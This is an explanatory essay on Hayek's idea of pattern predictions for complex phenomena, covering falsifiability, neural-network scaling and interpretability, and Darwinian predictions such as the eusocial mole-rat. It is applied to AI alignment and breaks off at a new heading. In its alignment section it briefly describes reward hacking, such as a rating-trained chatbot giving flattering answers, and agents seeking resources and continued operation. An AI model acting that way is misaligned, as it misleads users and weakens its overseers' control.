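# Hayek's pattern predictions for complex phenomena, and what they say about AI alignment claims

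## What Hayek meant by a pattern prediction

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) was an Austrian-born economist and political philosopher who shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 1974. He wrote several essays on how much science can hope to predict, and their main idea is the pattern prediction. This is a prediction that a certain kind of outcome will appear under stated conditions, without specifying which instance of that kind it will be. For example, an economist may be able to predict that a price ceiling below the market price will produce a shortage, but not which shops will run out or on what day. Hayek thought that science will often be limited to such predictions when it studies species, minds and markets. He still considered them scientific because observation could prove them wrong.

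Hayek used a companion term, "explanation of the principle", for an account of how a mechanism produces a kind of outcome when the facts needed to derive a particular case are missing. His wartime essay "Scientism and the Study of Society" gives an early example. People crossing rough country each pick what looks like the easiest way. Every crossing tramples the ground a little and makes that way easier for the next person, until a path forms. This explains how footpaths form in general, but where a particular path runs depends on who walked first and what stood in the way, which nobody recorded.

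Theorists of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, make similar kinds of claims, often about machines that nobody has built yet. Hayek wrote nothing about alignment, so applying his ideas to it extends them and requires understanding what he argued.

### From business cycles to method

Hayek made his name in the early 1930s with a theory of booms and slumps. *A Hayekian Explanation of Hayek's "Epistemic Turn"* (Scheall 2014) traces the theory's problems. *Prices and Production* (1931) relied on a single quantity, the "average period of production", to measure how long an economy's capital takes to yield finished goods. Critics attacked this measure, and Hayek came to agree that its definition was circular except under very restrictive assumptions, because the period both depended on the interest rate and helped determine it. The Swedish economist Gunnar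 Myrdal objected that the theory gave no role to entrepreneurs' expectations. Hayek spent most of the decade revising the theory. He later described the result, published in *The Pure Theory of Capital* (1941), as "so damned complicated it's almost impossible to follow it". He had begun the book to explain the business cycle, but it only sketched that explanation.

Scheall's thesis is that this disappointment pushed Hayek from economic theory towards the question of what economic theory can do. Hayek's own prefaces document the disappointment well. Scheall acknowledges that he is inferring that it caused the turn, and that he offers an explanation of the principle, with much of the historical detail still to fill in. Hayek himself gave more credit to psychology. Caldwell (2000), in *The Emergence of Hayek's Ideas on Cultural Evolution*, quotes him as saying that his views on explaining complex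 phenomena took shape largely while he worked on *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book about how the brain classifies stimuli. Hayek argued that an apparatus that classifies things must be more complex than any of the things it classifies, so a brain may grasp the principle on which brains work but can never completely explain its own workings. Both the disappointment and the psychology may well have influenced him.

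Hayek at first distinguished the natural sciences from the social sciences. Critics of this distinction included the philosopher Ernest Nagel and the mathematician Warren Weaver. From the mid-1950s, Hayek instead distinguished sciences of simple phenomena from sciences of complex phenomena, whether natural or social. Lewis and Lewin (2015), in *Orders, Orders, Everywhere*, present this change as a response to his critics.

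That distinction organizes *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), which Hayek salvaged from an unfinished manuscript on communication between systems. He opened the essay by complaining that discussions of scientific method had almost always taken classical physics as their model. He suggested that other sciences may proceed differently because their subject matter differs, not necessarily because they are backward. His main example came from natural science, the theory of evolution by natural selection, and economics played only a minor part.

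Hayek makes the argument most fully in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", which he wrote in 1961 and published in 1964 in a volume honouring the philosopher Karl Popper. He later cited the essay for the term "pattern prediction".

When Hayek gave his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), inflation was accelerating, and governments had for decades followed economists who taught that enough total spending would secure full employment. "As a profession we have made a mess of things", he said. He blamed the habit of imitating physics, and in particular of treating the factors that can be measured as the important ones.

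### A theory with blanks nobody can fill

To predict a particular event, one needs a theory of which circumstances the event depends on and knowledge of what those circumstances are in the case at hand. Hayek called the circumstances "data", a narrower use of the word than today's. Scheall (2015), in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, reconstructs the argument from these two requirements.

Hayek argued in 1964 that every equation or set of equations defines a class of patterns, and that particular values pick out the instance. For example, the formula y = ax + b, with a and b left blank, describes a family of straight lines. Setting a = 2 and b = 1 picks out one of them. Even with the blanks empty, the formula has some use because it excludes things. No line in the family can pass through three points that do not lie in a row.

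His favourite case was the system of price equations that economists owe to Léon Walras, a French economist of the nineteenth century. In simplified form there is one equation for each of n goods:

D<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>) = S<sub>i</sub>(p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub>), for i = 1, …, n

The left side is the amount of good i that people want to buy, and the right side is the amount that others want to sell. Both depend on all the prices at once, since a higher price for bread also affects sales of butter. Somebody who knew the exact form of every D and S could solve the system for the relative prices of all goods. But those functions reflect the tastes, plans and local knowledge of everyone in the market, and no observer can collect all that. Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of the theory, had already called it "absurd" to assume that anyone could. Hayek traced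 the idea back further, to sixteenth-century Spanish theologians who held that only God could know the "mathematical price" of a thing.

Hayek wrote that the theory of a complex field stays "algebraic". In a simple field, the general formula is used to calculate a numerical answer, but in a complex one it "becomes the final result of our theoretical efforts". From it we can predict only what kind of outcome will occur under given conditions. For example, we can predict that prices will form at which demand equals supply, but nobody can predict what those prices will be.

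Hayek thought the obstacle to predicting specific outcomes was missing data, not calculation. In the Nobel lecture he said modern computers should make it easy enough to derive the prediction if somebody had the data. Averages can't make up for the missing data. They work for what Weaver called disorganized complexity, where individual connections can be ignored, but markets show organized complexity, in which the arrangement of the parts matters. Hayek gave the example of a ball game between players of about equal skill. If spectators knew every player's attention, perceptions and physical condition (heart, lungs and muscles) at every moment, they could probably predict the result. They will never know this, but after watching for a short while they can work out which game it is and what kinds of move to expect.

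Scheall points out that Hayek mostly wrote as if the theory were complete and only the data were missing. Often the theory is incomplete too, because nobody has thought of a relevant variable or worked out how some of the variables are connected. Scheall calls this the "theory problem", alongside the "data problem" that Hayek stressed. An incomplete theory gives at best part of a pattern, even with perfect data. Hayek came close to saying this in a 1956 essay on specialization, where he warned that all the science relevant to a concrete case supplies only a small part of the basis for an opinion about it. But he did not work out that this makes pattern predictions weaker than he usually allowed.

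### Why this still counts as prediction

Hayek argued in 1955 that a forecast without particulars is still a prediction. People tend to reserve the word "prediction" for statements such as the exact minute of the next full moon, and to think less of negative ones, such as that the moon will not be full tomorrow. Hayek saw only a difference of degree between them. A traveller may find it more important to know that there will be no water on a journey than to have most positive information about the route. A statement that one will find x, y or z is also a prediction. So is a statement that excludes only one conceivable event, since that event may occur and prove it false.

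The 1964 essay has a more everyday example. Suppose Hayek tells a visitor that the rug in his study has a pattern made up of diamonds and meanders, the winding lines familiar from Greek borders. He doesn't give the colours or sizes of the shapes or say how they fit together. The visitor can still check the claim by looking at the rug. A plain or floral rug would refute it, but thousands of different rugs would fit the description.

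Both examples concern falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Popper had proposed this as the test that separates scientific statements from others, and Hayek thanked him for it in the Nobel lecture. However, a claim can be falsifiable and still convey little information. The rug claim and the claim that the room contains no elephant are both falsifiable, but a visitor learns much more from the rug claim because it rules out more. Popper called the amount a claim rules out its empirical content.

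The economics blogger DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day*, reads the no-water passage as a description of the economist's job, which is to warn the public that much of what it expects from government cannot be had, or not at the expected price. Such warnings can be useful, but the 1955 argument establishes only that they count as predictions. Whether a given warning is correct depends on the theory behind it. A traveller who is told "no water" by someone with a bad map may carry a heavy load unnecessarily.

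Hayek's own theory of unemployment shows how hard the testing can be. He attributed lasting unemployment to a mismatch between what people want to buy and where labour and other resources are employed, which distorted prices and wages keep in place. He said that if wages rose generally under a constant money supply and unemployment did not follow, this would count against the theory. Economists might be able to check for that. But in the same lecture he conceded that nobody can statistically test the theory's central mechanism, that departures from equilibrium prices leave goods and labour unsold, because nobody knows the equilibrium prices.

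Even the checkable consequence can be disputed. If wages rose and employment held up, a defender could reply that the money supply had not really been constant, or that workers had become more productive in the meantime. Philosophers call premises such as a constant money supply auxiliary assumptions. They are needed to derive an observation from a theory, and they can be blamed when the observation fails. Every science relies on them. Scheall gives the comic example of someone who believes that all swans are white and, on hearing of black ones in Australia, proposes that the Australian climate inverts bird watchers' colour vision. Scheall concludes that Hayek cannot have meant that one contrary observation finishes a theory. On his reading, a pattern prediction is falsifiable in the more modest sense that it rules out some events, and the occurrence of one of them counts against it.

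### Why Hayek distrusted laws

Hayek went further in a postscript to later versions of the 1964 essay and questioned whether complex fields have laws at all. He used "law" in the usual sense of a fixed link between two variables, a cause and an effect. Such links make sense where two or three variables account for what happens. In a system with many variables, one can still measure how one variable changes with another while holding the rest constant, but the resulting "law" is valid only for the values at which the rest were held.

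In the equation y = (u − v)x, the effect of x on y depends on u and v. When u is 3 and v is 1, y rises by 2 whenever x rises by 1, and a researcher who saw only such cases might propose a law that x raises y. When u is 1 and v is 3, the same increase in x lowers y by 2. Both findings are correct for the cases observed, but only the full equation holds for all values of u and v. Hayek concluded that for complex structures, too, the generally valid statement is the whole set of equations, from which one could derive an infinite number of particular laws.

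In 1974 Hayek criticized a law of this kind, the link between total spending and total employment. He granted that it had better statistical support than any rival explanation of unemployment, but still rejected it. He said the correlation was approximate, and that economists took it for the cause because it was the one thing they could measure. Many economists would dispute his account of unemployment, but the point about laws does not depend on it, since any two-variable rule from a many-variable system can fail when the other variables change.

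The postscript suggests that Hayek gave up hope of finding a short list of rules for complex fields in the form "more of this brings more of that", but still used equations and held that theories can fail. This is a narrower position than the one Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* attributes to him, which is that he questioned the whole model of science as exact prediction through laws.

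### The claims from AI alignment

Many of the claims that alignment theorists make have this form, but stating them requires a few terms. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers run it on examples, score the output, and use a program to adjust the weights in the direction that would have improved the score, repeating this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the score is a "reward", a number that the training process assigns to what the network has just done.

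A reward is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. If a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, the ratings are a proxy for the quality of its answers, and a flattering answer may earn a higher rating than a correct one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not want. An optimizer is any process or system that searches for options that score high on some measure. Training is an optimizer, and a trained network may be one too. An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by running programs or sending messages, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one.

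The three claims to examine are these:

- Strong optimizers exploit proxies: the harder a process searches for high scores on a proxy, the more likely it is to find options that score well and lack what the proxy stood for.
- Agents seek resources: agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as money, computing power and continued operation, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.
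- Training selects for certain traits: a training process favours whatever dispositions earn high scores under it, including ones that its designers never intended.

None of these claims gives particulars, such as which flaw in a proxy a system will find, what an agent will try to acquire, or when. The data, in Hayek's sense, are missing where the claims concern systems that do not exist yet. Each claim is a conditional prediction that a certain outcome follows if certain conditions hold. Dropping the conditions would turn it into what Popper called prophecy, an unconditional forecast of the course of history. Hayek's doubt about laws also applies, most obviously to the claim about proxies, which in its short form links just two variables, the strength of search and the risk of a bad result.

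To tell whether each claim is a pattern prediction or merely resembles one, we have to identify the mechanism and the conditions under which it operates, and then find something researchers could observe that would count against the claim.

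## Deciding whether the system is complex in Hayek's sense

In his Nobel lecture Hayek called pattern predictions "a second best", so the first step is to check whether the system can be predicted numerically. If it can, predicting only a pattern throws away useful information. Hayek accused his fellow economists of the opposite mistake of promising a number when nobody can know more than the pattern.

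### Weaver's three classes

Hayek took the main distinction from Warren Weaver, whose *Science and Complexity* (1948) divided scientific problems into three classes and used billiard balls to explain them. Nineteenth-century mechanics can trace a single ball across a table, which is a problem of simplicity, with only a few variables. Two or three balls are much harder, and with ten or fifteen the calculation becomes unmanageable, although the theory of how balls collide is the same.

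With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem becomes easier again. Nobody can follow a particular ball, but physicists can calculate how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second, or how far a ball travels on average between collisions. Weaver called this disorganized complexity. The method gets more accurate as the number of balls grows, and it doesn't require understanding the individual events. A life insurance company can't predict when a given customer will die, but it knows the average death rate well enough to stay in business.

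The averages work only if the balls move haphazardly. Weaver imagined lining them up parallel to one rail and sending them all straight across the table. They would never collide with each other or with two of the four rails. A formula for the average number of collisions would be useless, even if the number of balls and their speeds were the same.

Weaver's remaining class is organized complexity, in which many factors form a connected whole. His examples include the price of wheat and the way genes shape an adult organism. He also asked why one substance is poisonous when its mirror image, made of the same atoms, is harmless. Averaging over the atoms could not explain the difference, because both substances contain the same ones.

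Weaver wanted science to learn to handle such problems within fifty years, and he expected electronic computers and interdisciplinary teams to help. Hayek adopted Weaver's classes but did not share his optimism, because he thought the usual obstacle was missing data, which faster calculation does not supply.

### Hayek's criterion and where it is vague

In *The theory of complex phenomena*, Hayek (1964) proposed measuring complexity by the minimum number of distinct variables a formula or model needs to reproduce the characteristic pattern of a structure.

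Hayek measures complexity by the number of variables a model needs to reproduce a pattern, not the number of parts in the system. A litre of gas contains far more molecules than an economy has people. But the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of the gas using a single constant, R, so the pressure of a gas is a simple phenomenon by Hayek's measure.

Hayek gave no threshold, and later said that simple and complex phenomena differ in degree. Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, finds that Hayek described complexity both by the number of variables and by how they are connected, but never worked out how the two relate. Neither feature is enough to identify organized complexity, because simple systems also have connected variables and disorganized systems have many variables. Fiori argues that Hayek tacitly came to favor the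 number of variables, although the connections explain more. Counting only the variables in the smallest adequate model answers part of this objection, because it classifies a gas as simple, but it doesn't explain why averaging works for some sets of connections and not others.

The count also depends on the level of description. Fiori draws on the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who held that a structure is simple or complex depending on how we describe it. An astronomer may treat a whole star as one unit, while a nuclear physicist finds a single atom complex. Simon also observed that many systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly among the cubicles of a room and slowly between rooms,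 so someone predicting the temperatures in one room over the next hour can ignore most of the building.

In practice, the test works better on a question than on a whole system. This goes a little beyond Hayek, although his criterion already requires choosing which pattern the model has to reproduce. The analyst names the quantity to predict, looks for the smallest model that reproduces it, and checks whether anybody can measure that model's variables. The same country may be simple for predicting how many of its people will die next year and complex for predicting what they will pay for wheat.

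### The case against statistics

Hayek argues that statistics cannot explain organized structures because computing an average or a frequency means treating the elements as if they had no systematic connection with each other. This is harmless for gas molecules, but it discards the connections needed to explain an organized structure.

In his 1964 essay, Hayek imagined that computers were natural objects, found in large numbers, whose behaviour we wanted to predict. He thought we would never succeed without knowing the mathematical theory built into them, and that no amount of data on the correlations between their inputs and outputs would bring us closer.

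In an introduction to a reprint of the essay, the management scholar Mihnea Moldoveanu takes the example as a lesson about concepts. Someone who has the code can describe a computer in terms of algorithms instead of electric charges, and can then use statistics to test a different set of hypotheses. On this reading, statistics can be useful once somebody has worked out what to count.

Hayek's confidence is easy to understand. Suppose that one of the found computers multiplies pairs of ten-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible pairs, so a record of a billion past cases would cover roughly one in 80 billion, and the next pair would almost certainly be missing. Somebody who guessed that the machine multiplies could predict every case. But Hayek assumed that a person has to guess the rule. Machine learning can also search for it, using examples. *There Will Be a Scientific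 Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) surveys several studies of neural networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. These networks learned methods with a recognizable mathematical structure, although they were trained only on examples.

### Proteins as a test

Hayek added that probably nobody would seriously claim that statistics could explain even organic molecules, which he considered not very complex compared with organisms or societies. Proteins are organic molecules, chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it mainly on known structures from a public database. For each new protein, the program also looks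 up related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

Hayek's remark was therefore wrong about what statistics could predict, but the same essay contains a possible reply. He allowed that statistics might help where we have information about many complex structures of the same kind, so that we count whole structures rather than their parts, and where we can identify the kind without relying on the statistics. The protein database meets both conditions. It holds well over a hundred thousand structures, and chemists can recognize a protein without statistics. AlphaFold is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, which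 suggests that its success depends on having many instances to learn from.

This reply only partly succeeds. Hayek introduced the found computers to show how little statistics contribute even with a large population of whole structures, and AlphaFold shows that they can contribute a great deal. He could still respond that AlphaFold predicts the final shape without explaining the steps by which a chain folds. He could also say that by "statistics" he meant frequencies and correlations, whereas a neural network is a model with a huge number of connected variables, which is closer to the kind of theory he thought necessary. Both points are fair, but much of this model was learned from examples, even though AlphaFold's designers built in some knowledge of geometry and chemistry.

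Lovasz (2023), in *F. A. Hayek, Complexity Pioneer*, answers the charge that Hayek was naive because he lived before data science. Lovasz points to Hayek's principle that a classifying apparatus must be more complex than the things it classifies. This principle doesn't depend on the technology of the day, but it doesn't rule out AlphaFold, because the network has tens of millions of weights and a typical protein has a few thousand atoms.

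The remaining part of Hayek's case is a condition to check. Statistics can predict organized structures if there are many instances of the same kind and the next case resembles them. Proteins meet this condition because the physics of folding doesn't change from year to year, but economies mostly don't. There are few models among the most capable AI systems, and developers keep changing how they build them, so a forecaster has a small sample and good reason to doubt that the next model will resemble the earlier ones.

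Some evidence suggests that neural networks have a lot in common. Simon and colleagues describe image generators of different designs that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Networks trained on different tasks also develop similar internal representations, although how similar they appear depends heavily on the measure researchers use.

### Where averages work in neural networks

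Neural networks are unusual among complex systems because most of the data about them are available. Simon and colleagues note that engineers can record every weight and every intermediate value during training, and conclude that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than hidden facts. Anyone with a model's weights can run it to get its answer to a given input. But nobody can run a model that does not exist yet, or try every possible input, so it matters which quantities can be derived from a shorter description.

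The clearest case is the loss, a number that measures a network's average error on a set of examples. Within one family of designs, the final loss on new examples depends smoothly on three variables: network size, data and computation. For computation alone, the relationship is L = aC<sup>−b</sup>, where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89.

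The loss is a simple phenomenon by Hayek's criterion, even in a network with billions of weights. The curve is also a law of the type he distrusted, one that holds only while the design and the data stay similar. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict b from the properties of the data and the network, so researchers have to measure it.

Another regularity concerns how training changes the weights. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which height represents error. In gradient descent, the basic training method, each step moves the weights downhill by the slope multiplied by a number called the learning rate, η. In a valley of curvature k, a step moves a weight at distance x from the bottom to (1 − ηk)x. If k is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. When researchers use the whole training set for every step, the curvature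 in the most sharply curved direction typically rises and then levels off near 2/η, or about 200 with a learning rate of 0.01. This happens in networks of different designs, but it does not determine where in the landscape a network will end up.

Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics obey no simple general law, or at least don't seem to until somebody plots them against the right quantity. So a forecaster can't assume that a quantity is predictable just because it is an average.

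There is also a theoretical reason to expect averages to work. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which adds up signals from the layer before it. If the layers are very wide, each neuron adds up so many signals that their individual details average out, much as individual collisions do on Weaver's huge table. Roberts and Yaida (2021) worked out the consequences in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin. If the layers were infinitely wide, one could solve the equations of training exactly. Engineers give a network random weights before training, so different runs produce different trained networks. With infinitely wide layers, these networks' outputs would follow a bell curve.

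However, such a network would not learn representations, which are the useful internal descriptions of an input that real networks develop, such as the edges in a picture. Its internal responses would stay as random as they were at the start. Roberts and Yaida explain that training normally amplifies slight correlations between neurons, but that averaging over infinitely many signals removes those correlations.

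They fix this by adding a correction proportional to 1/n, where n is the width of a layer. How much the correction matters depends on the depth-to-width ratio, r = L/n, where L now stands for the number of layers:

- As r approaches zero, the neurons stop interacting and the infinite-width average is accurate.
- When r is small but not zero, the neurons interact and the network learns representations. The corrected theory still describes the distribution of trained networks accurately.
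- When r is much larger than 1, the network behaves chaotically. Results vary so much between random starting points that no average describes them.

A network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons each has a depth-to-width ratio of 0.01. Roberts and Yaida hold that most practical networks have fairly small ratios. They developed the theory mainly for a basic type of network, so applying it to current language models is an extrapolation.

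Other work has reduced the conflict between averaging and learning. Simon and colleagues describe a different infinite-width limit, in which engineers shrink the final layer's weights more strongly as the network gets wider. The other weights then change more to compensate, and the network does learn features. They also reproduce a small experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers scaled the larger network's output down, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. When they scaled the output up, the loss still fell even though the weights barely moved, so a falling loss is compatible with very different changes inside the network.

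Weaver's row of billiard balls suggests a way to understand this, although he was not writing about neural networks. A network is highly disorganized at first because its weights are random, and training then arranges them. Averages can still predict some quantities well, but what the trained network can do depends on how training arranged its weights.

### Where arrangement matters

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) drew attention to this contrast early on. The loss of language models fell smoothly as developers made them larger, but particular abilities could appear abruptly. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, while the largest version did so about 80% of the time. These models are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about how far such jumps can be predicted.

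Part of the abruptness came from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) pointed out in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p<sup>4</sup>. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.95, that probability rises from about 6% to about 81%, so a steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Knowing this helps forecasters who can measure p, but users mostly care whether the whole answer is right.

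Choosing a better measure does not always help. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Trying to fit a curve to a particular ability is reasonable, but success on one task is weak evidence that the method will work on another.

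Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour. Simon and colleagues liken it to biology, and they liken their own mathematical approach to physics. They place the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals at a third level, psychology. They describe interpretability as still largely qualitative, which they think is natural because functions that are meaningful to people are hard to express in mathematics. For example, people train networks to tell dogs from cats because it is very difficult to write a formula that does this from the pixels of a picture.

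Many interpretability researchers think single neurons mix unrelated concepts, which would make them poor units for describing a network, though others dispute this. Many look instead for features, each of which ideally stands for a single concept. According to Simon and colleagues, a core assumption of this research is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal values, meaning a particular combination of neurons.

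If that assumption holds, features may be suitable variables for a theory of what networks do. Networks would then be easier to study, but not necessarily simple in Hayek's sense. We could know what each feature stands for and still not know how the features work together, and a single answer may depend on a great many of them. A behaviour would be simpler if it depended on a small part of the network with only weak links to the rest, as in Herbert Simon's nearly decomposable systems. Interpretability researchers often assume something similar, and Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of when this assumption is true.

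### Sorting questions about a model

The same model can therefore be simple for one question and complex for another:

| Question | What the answer depends on | What one can predict |
|---|---|---|
| What loss will a larger model of the same design reach? | Size, data and computation | A number, using a curve fitted to smaller models |
| What will this model answer to this input? | Its weights, which the developer has | The answer itself, by running the model |
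| How well will a larger model do a particular task? | The task, the scoring and details of the training | A number for some tasks, a pattern for others |
| What mechanisms will a network develop during training? | How training arranges the weights | Usually only a pattern |
| Which flaw in its reward will a future model exploit? | The details of a model and a reward that do not exist yet | Only a pattern |

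The alignment claims about proxies, resources and selected traits mostly belong in the last two rows. Frequencies are a partial exception, because a developer who trains many similar models can count how often a kind of behaviour appears and estimate how often it will appear in the next batch. Insurers use death rates in the same way. The method works only as long as the next batch resembles the previous ones.

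## Stating the mechanism, its conditions and the kind of outcome

A forecaster who has settled for a pattern prediction must next word it so that it can fail. A full statement has four parts. For the claim that a price ceiling below the market price will produce a shortage, they might read:

- Mechanism: at a lower price, people want to buy more of a good and sellers offer less of it.
- Conditions: the authorities enforce the ceiling, and nobody subsidizes the sellers.
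- Kind of outcome: some people who are willing to pay the ceiling price can't get the good.
- Exclusions: under these conditions, everyone who wants the good at the ceiling price still gets it.

This list is a reconstruction from Hayek's discussion of natural selection, which he thought was probably the best illustration of a theory of complex phenomena. He never set out the list himself. Alignment theorists often use natural selection as an analogy for training. The theory is also a good model for how to word predictions, because biologists and philosophers have argued for a century and a half about what would refute it.

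### Hayek's reading of Darwin

In his 1964 essay, Hayek treated the theory of evolution as the description of a mechanism. Organisms make copies of themselves, the copies vary in ways that they pass on, and the variants compete, so that those better able to survive leave more descendants. Hayek expected this to produce a great variety of structures adapted to their surroundings and to each other. The history of which species descended from which is an application of the theory to what happened on Earth, and Hayek called it a misconception to take that history for the theory itself, as people often do.

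This reading affects what would count as a refutation. Hayek imagined biologists discovering that humans and apes had no recent common ancestor and had grown alike from very different beginnings, as some marsupial and placental carnivores did. That would refute a claim about human descent but not the mechanism. He then gave two observations that would refute the theory itself. Horses might suddenly begin to bear foals with wings, or puppies might eventually be born without a hind paw after people had cut it off in generation after generation of dogs.

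### Testing the two examples

Both examples depend on more than the mechanism Hayek described. Charles Darwin thought organisms could inherit some traits their parents had acquired, such as the effects of using an organ a lot or very little. In the last edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1872), he called the evidence for inherited injuries inconclusive, but reports of experiments on guinea pigs made him reluctant to rule them out. If puppies had been born without the paw, he could have accepted inherited injury as one more source of variation for natural selection.

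The German biologist August Weismann did much to rule out the paw case. He argued that changes to the body cannot reach the cells that produce eggs and sperm. In the 1880s he cut off the tails of mice for five generations, and none of their roughly 900 offspring had a shortened tail. According to Physiology News, the founders of the modern synthesis, which joined natural selection to genetics in the first half of the twentieth century, also sought to keep the inheritance of acquired traits out of the theory. Puppies born without the paw would therefore refute a later theory of heredity, which Hayek used as an unstated auxiliary assumption.

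The winged foals raise a similar problem. Natural selection works on whatever variants appear, so the mechanism alone does not determine how large a single variation can be. Darwin assumed that the useful ones are small, and his ally Thomas Huxley told him in 1859 that insisting on this was an unnecessary difficulty. Under Darwin's assumption, a working wing would take many generations of coordinated changes in bones, muscles and nerves, so sudden wings are impossible rather than just very improbable. A forecaster using the four-part form would list the assumptions about heredity and the size of variations among the conditions.

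Darwin proposed a test that follows more directly from the mechanism. He wrote in the *Origin* that proof of a structure formed for the exclusive good of another species would "annihilate my theory". A variant spreads because it helps its own bearers to leave descendants, so selection can't build a trait that benefits only another species. Some writers had suggested that the rattlesnake has its rattle to warn its prey, which would make the rattle such a trait, but Darwin didn't believe them.

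The word "exclusive" makes this test hard to apply. Aphids excrete a sweet liquid that ants eat, apparently for the ants' benefit. Darwin answered that the liquid is sticky and that the aphids probably gain from having ants remove it. He may well have been right, but a defender of the theory can nearly always suggest a hidden benefit. The test must also specify who does the selecting. Dairy cows give far more milk than their calves need, but this doesn't contradict Darwin's theory, because farmers chose which cows to breed.

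### Popper's objection about conditions

Popper's intellectual autobiography of 1974 contradicted the account of Darwin that Hayek's essay had given ten years earlier. Popper denied that Darwinism was a testable scientific theory and called it a "metaphysical research programme", a framework that suggests testable theories without being testable itself. One of his reasons was that "the fittest survive" becomes almost a tautology if "the fittest" means those that survive.

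Popper also imagined that explorers found life on Mars consisting of just three species of bacteria. Darwinians would keep their theory and say that only these three variants had been fit enough to survive. Popper concluded that the theory predicts variety at best under favourable conditions, which one can hardly describe except as the conditions in which variety appears. He granted that the theory makes one real prediction, that change is gradual, which the winged foals would violate.

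The objection about Mars is a fair criticism of how Hayek stated the theory. He expected the mechanism to produce great variety "in the course of time" but said little about when it would not do so.

Popper later withdrew part of his verdict. In a 1978 paper, quoted in Matt (2010), *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution*, he said he was glad to "make a recantation". He had changed his mind about whether natural selection was testable, though he still thought it worked as a research programme. He explained there that the theory is testable when stated strongly enough, but that this strong version has exceptions, because selection alone does not explain everything that evolves.

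Popper's retraction does not remove the problem he found with conditions. If the only way to recognize favourable conditions is to see the predicted outcome, the prediction cannot fail. The conditions must be described so that somebody can check them before looking at the result. Two later predictions from natural selection come much closer to meeting this requirement than the general theory does.

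### A mammal that lives like a termite

Ants, honeybees and termites are eusocial, which means that one or a few females bear the young while sterile workers help raise them. In the mid-1970s biologists knew of no eusocial vertebrate. *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* (Braude 1997) describes how the American biologist Richard Alexander worked out what one would look like.

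Alexander was responding to a dispute about eusocial insects. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton had pointed to the genetics of ants, bees and wasps. Their males develop from unfertilized eggs and have one set of chromosomes, while females have two. A father passes his only set to every daughter, so full sisters share three quarters of their genes on average, whereas a mother and daughter share half. A female can therefore spread more of her genes by raising sisters than by having offspring. Alexander argued in 1974 that parental care mattered more, partly because it lets parents manipulate their offspring into helping. His critics objected that birds and mammals also care for their young, so some of them ought to be eusocial too.

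Alexander reasoned from termites that nest inside logs, though he could have replied that birds and mammals have far fewer species than insects and have had less time to evolve. The termites' nest is safe, the workers can enlarge it, and they can reach plenty of food with little risk. Hardly any log could hold a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would have to live underground, which suggested a mammal, specifically a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, because scattered grubs and small roots suit animals that forage alone. Such tubers are common in tropical regions with a dry season, where plants use them to store water. Hard clay would keep digging predators out. These features pointed to the open woodland or scrub of Africa. The main predator would be something like a snake, which can enter a burrow but can be stopped by one or a few self-sacrificing defenders.

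Alexander presented this description in guest lectures in 1975 and 1976. In Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent of East Africa, and suggested contacting Jennifer Jarvis, who had studied the animal's ecology and physiology. Nobody yet knew how the species lived socially. Jarvis described it in *Eusociality in a Mammal* (1981). In a colony of 40 animals that she observed in the laboratory, only one female bred. The rest formed two or three castes that differed in size and in the work they did.

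Braude counts twelve features in Alexander's description, but several follow from one another, so they are not twelve independent successes. Most of them also served to identify the animal, and biologists already knew that naked mole-rats lived underground in Africa. The real test was whether an animal that matched the ecological description would have a queen and workers. Most burrowing rodents do not live in such colonies, so the prediction could easily have failed.

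Later research showed that hard clay is not a necessary condition, though Alexander had a sensible reason for including it. Many biologists also count the Damaraland mole-rat of southern Africa as eusocial, and it digs in sand.

### Predicting the share of sons

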